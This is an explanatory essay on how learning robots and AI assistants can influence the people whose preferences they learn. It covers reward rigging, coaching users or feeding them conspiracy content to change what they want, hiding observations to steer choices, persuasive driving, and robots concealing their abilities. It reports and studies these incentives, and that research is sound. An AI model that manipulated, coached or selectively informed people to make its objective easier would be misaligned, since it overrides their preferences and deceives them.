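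An agent may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent could visit a parent before collecting either money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent stayed away from them and took the money. Without an answer, it gave each career equal weight, so it expected a score of 4.9. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, while an agent that followed what the mother would have said scored 0.9. Information normally can't have negative value to a robot that is free to ignore it, but here an answer would have replaced the agent's objective with one that was harder to satisfy.

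The agent that scored 0.9 used Armstrong and colleagues' proposed fix, which defines the reward by a counterfactual. For a robot, the target could be the preference the person would have expressed if the robot had not probed them. The robot can still influence what the person says, but this no longer changes the target. The difficulty is estimating that preference. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so removing all influence could also remove some useful ways to correct the robot.

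### Why an entropy bonus isn't enough

Entropy measures how sure the robot is, regardless of how it became sure. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose goal depends on a coin toss. Normally the agent has to win, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it has to lose. Under either rule, each side is equally likely to be the one that should win, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier. The toss removes 1 bit of uncertainty under either rule, so an entropy bonus would give the agent no reason to keep the original one.

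A bonus can even favour changing the person. Let $\theta_0$ be what the person wants before the robot acts and $\theta_1$ what they want afterwards. Suppose the two types are equally likely, and that the robot could coach people until 95% of them prefer shooting, whatever they wanted before. (The numbers are invented.)

| Robot's action | Fall in uncertainty about $\theta_1$ | Information about $\theta_0$ |
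|---|---|---|
| Watches a free choice by someone who errs 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Coaches the person | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

A robot that is trying to be sure of the current preference chooses coaching, and it doesn't need to watch the person afterwards. A bonus based on $I(\theta_0;a_H)$, the information that the response gives about the original preference, would favour the free choice. But this bonus only withholds a reward for coaching, without penalising it, so the robot could still have a reason to coach if that made the task easier.

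The probing car designed by Sadigh and colleagues couldn't plan to change a driver in this way, because its model treats the driver's internal state as fixed. But it could misread a change that it caused. Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. The car would then wrongly infer that the driver had been aggressive from the start.

### Preferences that a robot can change

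To represent such changes, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the human reward evolve along with the state of the world:

$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

In their definition, a system influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots$ compared with doing nothing. This covers both bad influence and good, such as a tutor getting a student interested in mathematics.

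In Carroll and colleagues' central example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a believer, and he then rates seeing them at +100. If the system maximizes Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment, converting him produces a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause it.

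The same could happen in the monster game. Suppose a person prefers bait, and the robot can give up 3 points to coach them into preferring shooting. The team then earns 7 per round instead of 6, so coaching increases the team's total if more than three rounds remain. By the person's original preference, each of those rounds is worth only 3. The reward function alone doesn't determine whether the robot should respect the original preference or the coached one.

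Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Judging everything by the person's original reward removes the direct gain from converting Bob, but it can hold people to preferences they would otherwise outgrow. It can even lead a system to change someone, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant serving this ambition encourages him into a life he comes to hate. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, which often leaves only inaction.

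These are small constructed examples, and they assume the system knows every possible reward function and how each one changes. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Even though no objective is perfect, some probes are less troubling than others, since asking someone which role they want is much less likely to change their values than months of persuasion.

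### Hiding something in order to learn

A robot can also influence a choice by controlling what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals sometimes has a reason to do this.

In one of their examples, a person is choosing between two computers to run a job. Both use ordinary processors (CPUs), and the person only slightly prefers one brand to the other. The assistant will later have to choose for them between a CPU machine and one with graphics processors (GPUs), and they strongly prefer one of those types. If the assistant makes one of the current machines look like a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. In a kitchen, a robot could put a "sugar" label on one of two jars of salt and see which one the person reached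 for.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, the best joint strategy requires either this kind of interference or a person who gives up some immediate reward to send a signal. For instance, the person could pick the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs", but only if both sides had agreed on this code. They also prove that neither is needed if both sides can communicate freely. For that proof, they assume that talking carries no penalty and that each side understands the other perfectly. Real conversations take time and can go wrong, so an assistant could still have a reason to interfere.

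Another reason is human error. Suppose a person has to pick one of two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better option, while the full manual also gives its value. A noisily rational person with $\beta=1$ earns an average reward of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, the person errs less often when the better option is worth 7, but more often when it is worth 1.

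Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which an assistant could hide some of five products from a shopper. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which in effect made the choice for the shopper. They didn't test this on people. They prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a person who takes what the assistant shows them at face value can't, and might reasonably feel deceived.

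### Safety, comfort and trust

Even an honest probe can be dangerous or unpleasant. In their study with eight drivers, Sadigh and colleagues measured only how well the car estimated the drivers' attention, not whether they felt safe or minded the probes. The researchers describe safe exploration as crucial for future work.

The weight $\lambda$ on the task in their objective limits the risk the car will take to gain information, but doesn't eliminate it. The car chooses a probe only if the expected information gain is at least $\lambda$ times the expected loss on the task. It can't gain more bits than the entropy of its belief, $H(b)$, so the largest expected loss it will accept is $H(b)/\lambda$. With 1 bit of uncertainty, $\lambda=1$ and a penalty of 1,000 for a crash, it would accept up to one extra crash per thousand probes.

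A stricter approach limits the task cost before the robot considers anything else. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The planner effectively discards any path whose average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds a threshold. From the remaining paths, one version of the planner favours those that make the car hard to predict, so that the driver becomes cautious and yields. Another favours paths that make the car's intention to give way clear. A third switches between the two, becoming unpredictable when too few merges succeed or the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

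Thirty people drove against all three versions in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. Drivers yielded less to the predictable car and took more advantage of it over time. The switching car got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one did. The table shows median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Predictable | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
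| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

All three versions had the same limit on task cost, so the limit didn't protect people's trust. The ratings don't isolate the effect of predictability, however, because the predictable car was also the most willing to give way. Mun and colleagues simulated a predictable but assertive car, and simulated drivers yielded to it no more often than to the predictable, accommodating one. This result is unsurprising, because those drivers were programmed to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when not. Mun and colleagues didn't test the assertive car with people.

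This car was meant to get drivers to yield, not to learn what they wanted. A driver who yields because they can't tell what the car will do hasn't shown that they are considerate. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) also explicitly try to change drivers' intentions. They assume that a driver who thinks the car will go first tends to yield, so the car plans movements that suggest it will. At a simulated intersection, the car influenced the driver while keeping the estimated risk of coming too close below a set limit. If such a car then predicts that the driver will yield, the prediction partly reflects the car's own influence on the driver.

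### Ways to make probing more acceptable

A robot can choose probes it can undo. For example, a car can return to its lane, and a robot that has claimed a role can offer it back. This protects the person's options, but the probe may still have a lasting effect on their attitude to the robot. In the study by Mun and colleagues, the cars went back to their starting positions after every merge, yet drivers still learned to exploit the predictable car.

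A robot can also make its mistakes less serious by choosing general actions, like the cooking robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, or by keeping wider safety margins when it is uncertain, like the car designed by Wang and colleagues, but neither approach measures whether the person minds.

Telling people what the robot is trying to learn would let them object or answer the question directly. But people who know about the test may start teaching the robot or trying to please it, so the robot would need a human model that allows for this when interpreting their behaviour. An explanation may also not be enough for consent. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, points out that social robots can trigger instinctive emotional responses, for instance by smiling, and questions whether users can be informed well enough to consent to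 this kind of influence.

Questions can also show the person what the robot has already learned. In an example from *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that doesn't. The person's answer tells the robot about height, but the question makes the robot seem confused about stacking. A better question compares two paths that both end at the stack, one of which starts high and comes down.

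To choose such questions, the robot models the person as learning from the options it shows. If both options stack the dishes correctly, the person infers that the robot is confident about stacking. In simulations and user studies, questions chosen only to inform the robot gave people no more insight into what it had learned than random questions did. The robot, in turn, learned no more from questions chosen only to show its learning than from random ones. When questions were chosen for both purposes, people stayed informed and the robot learned as quickly as with the best existing methods. Showing a guess carries some risk of persuasion, since a person without a strong view might go along with it.

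Being open about the robot's abilities doesn't always improve the team's results. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey studied teams in which the person didn't know what the robot could do. When a person and a robot build a tower together, for example, a capable robot could reveal its ability by reaching for a large, distant block. But if the task is short or the person is slow to learn from the robot's actions, the team can do better when the robot uses the small blocks, whether or not it can reach the large ones.

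In online and in-person studies with 43 people in total, participants earned more in short interactions with robots that hid their abilities than with transparent robots, and rated the two about the same. The robots hid their own abilities, not what they had concluded about their partners. People who accept working with a robot of unknown abilities might still object to finding out that it had been testing them.
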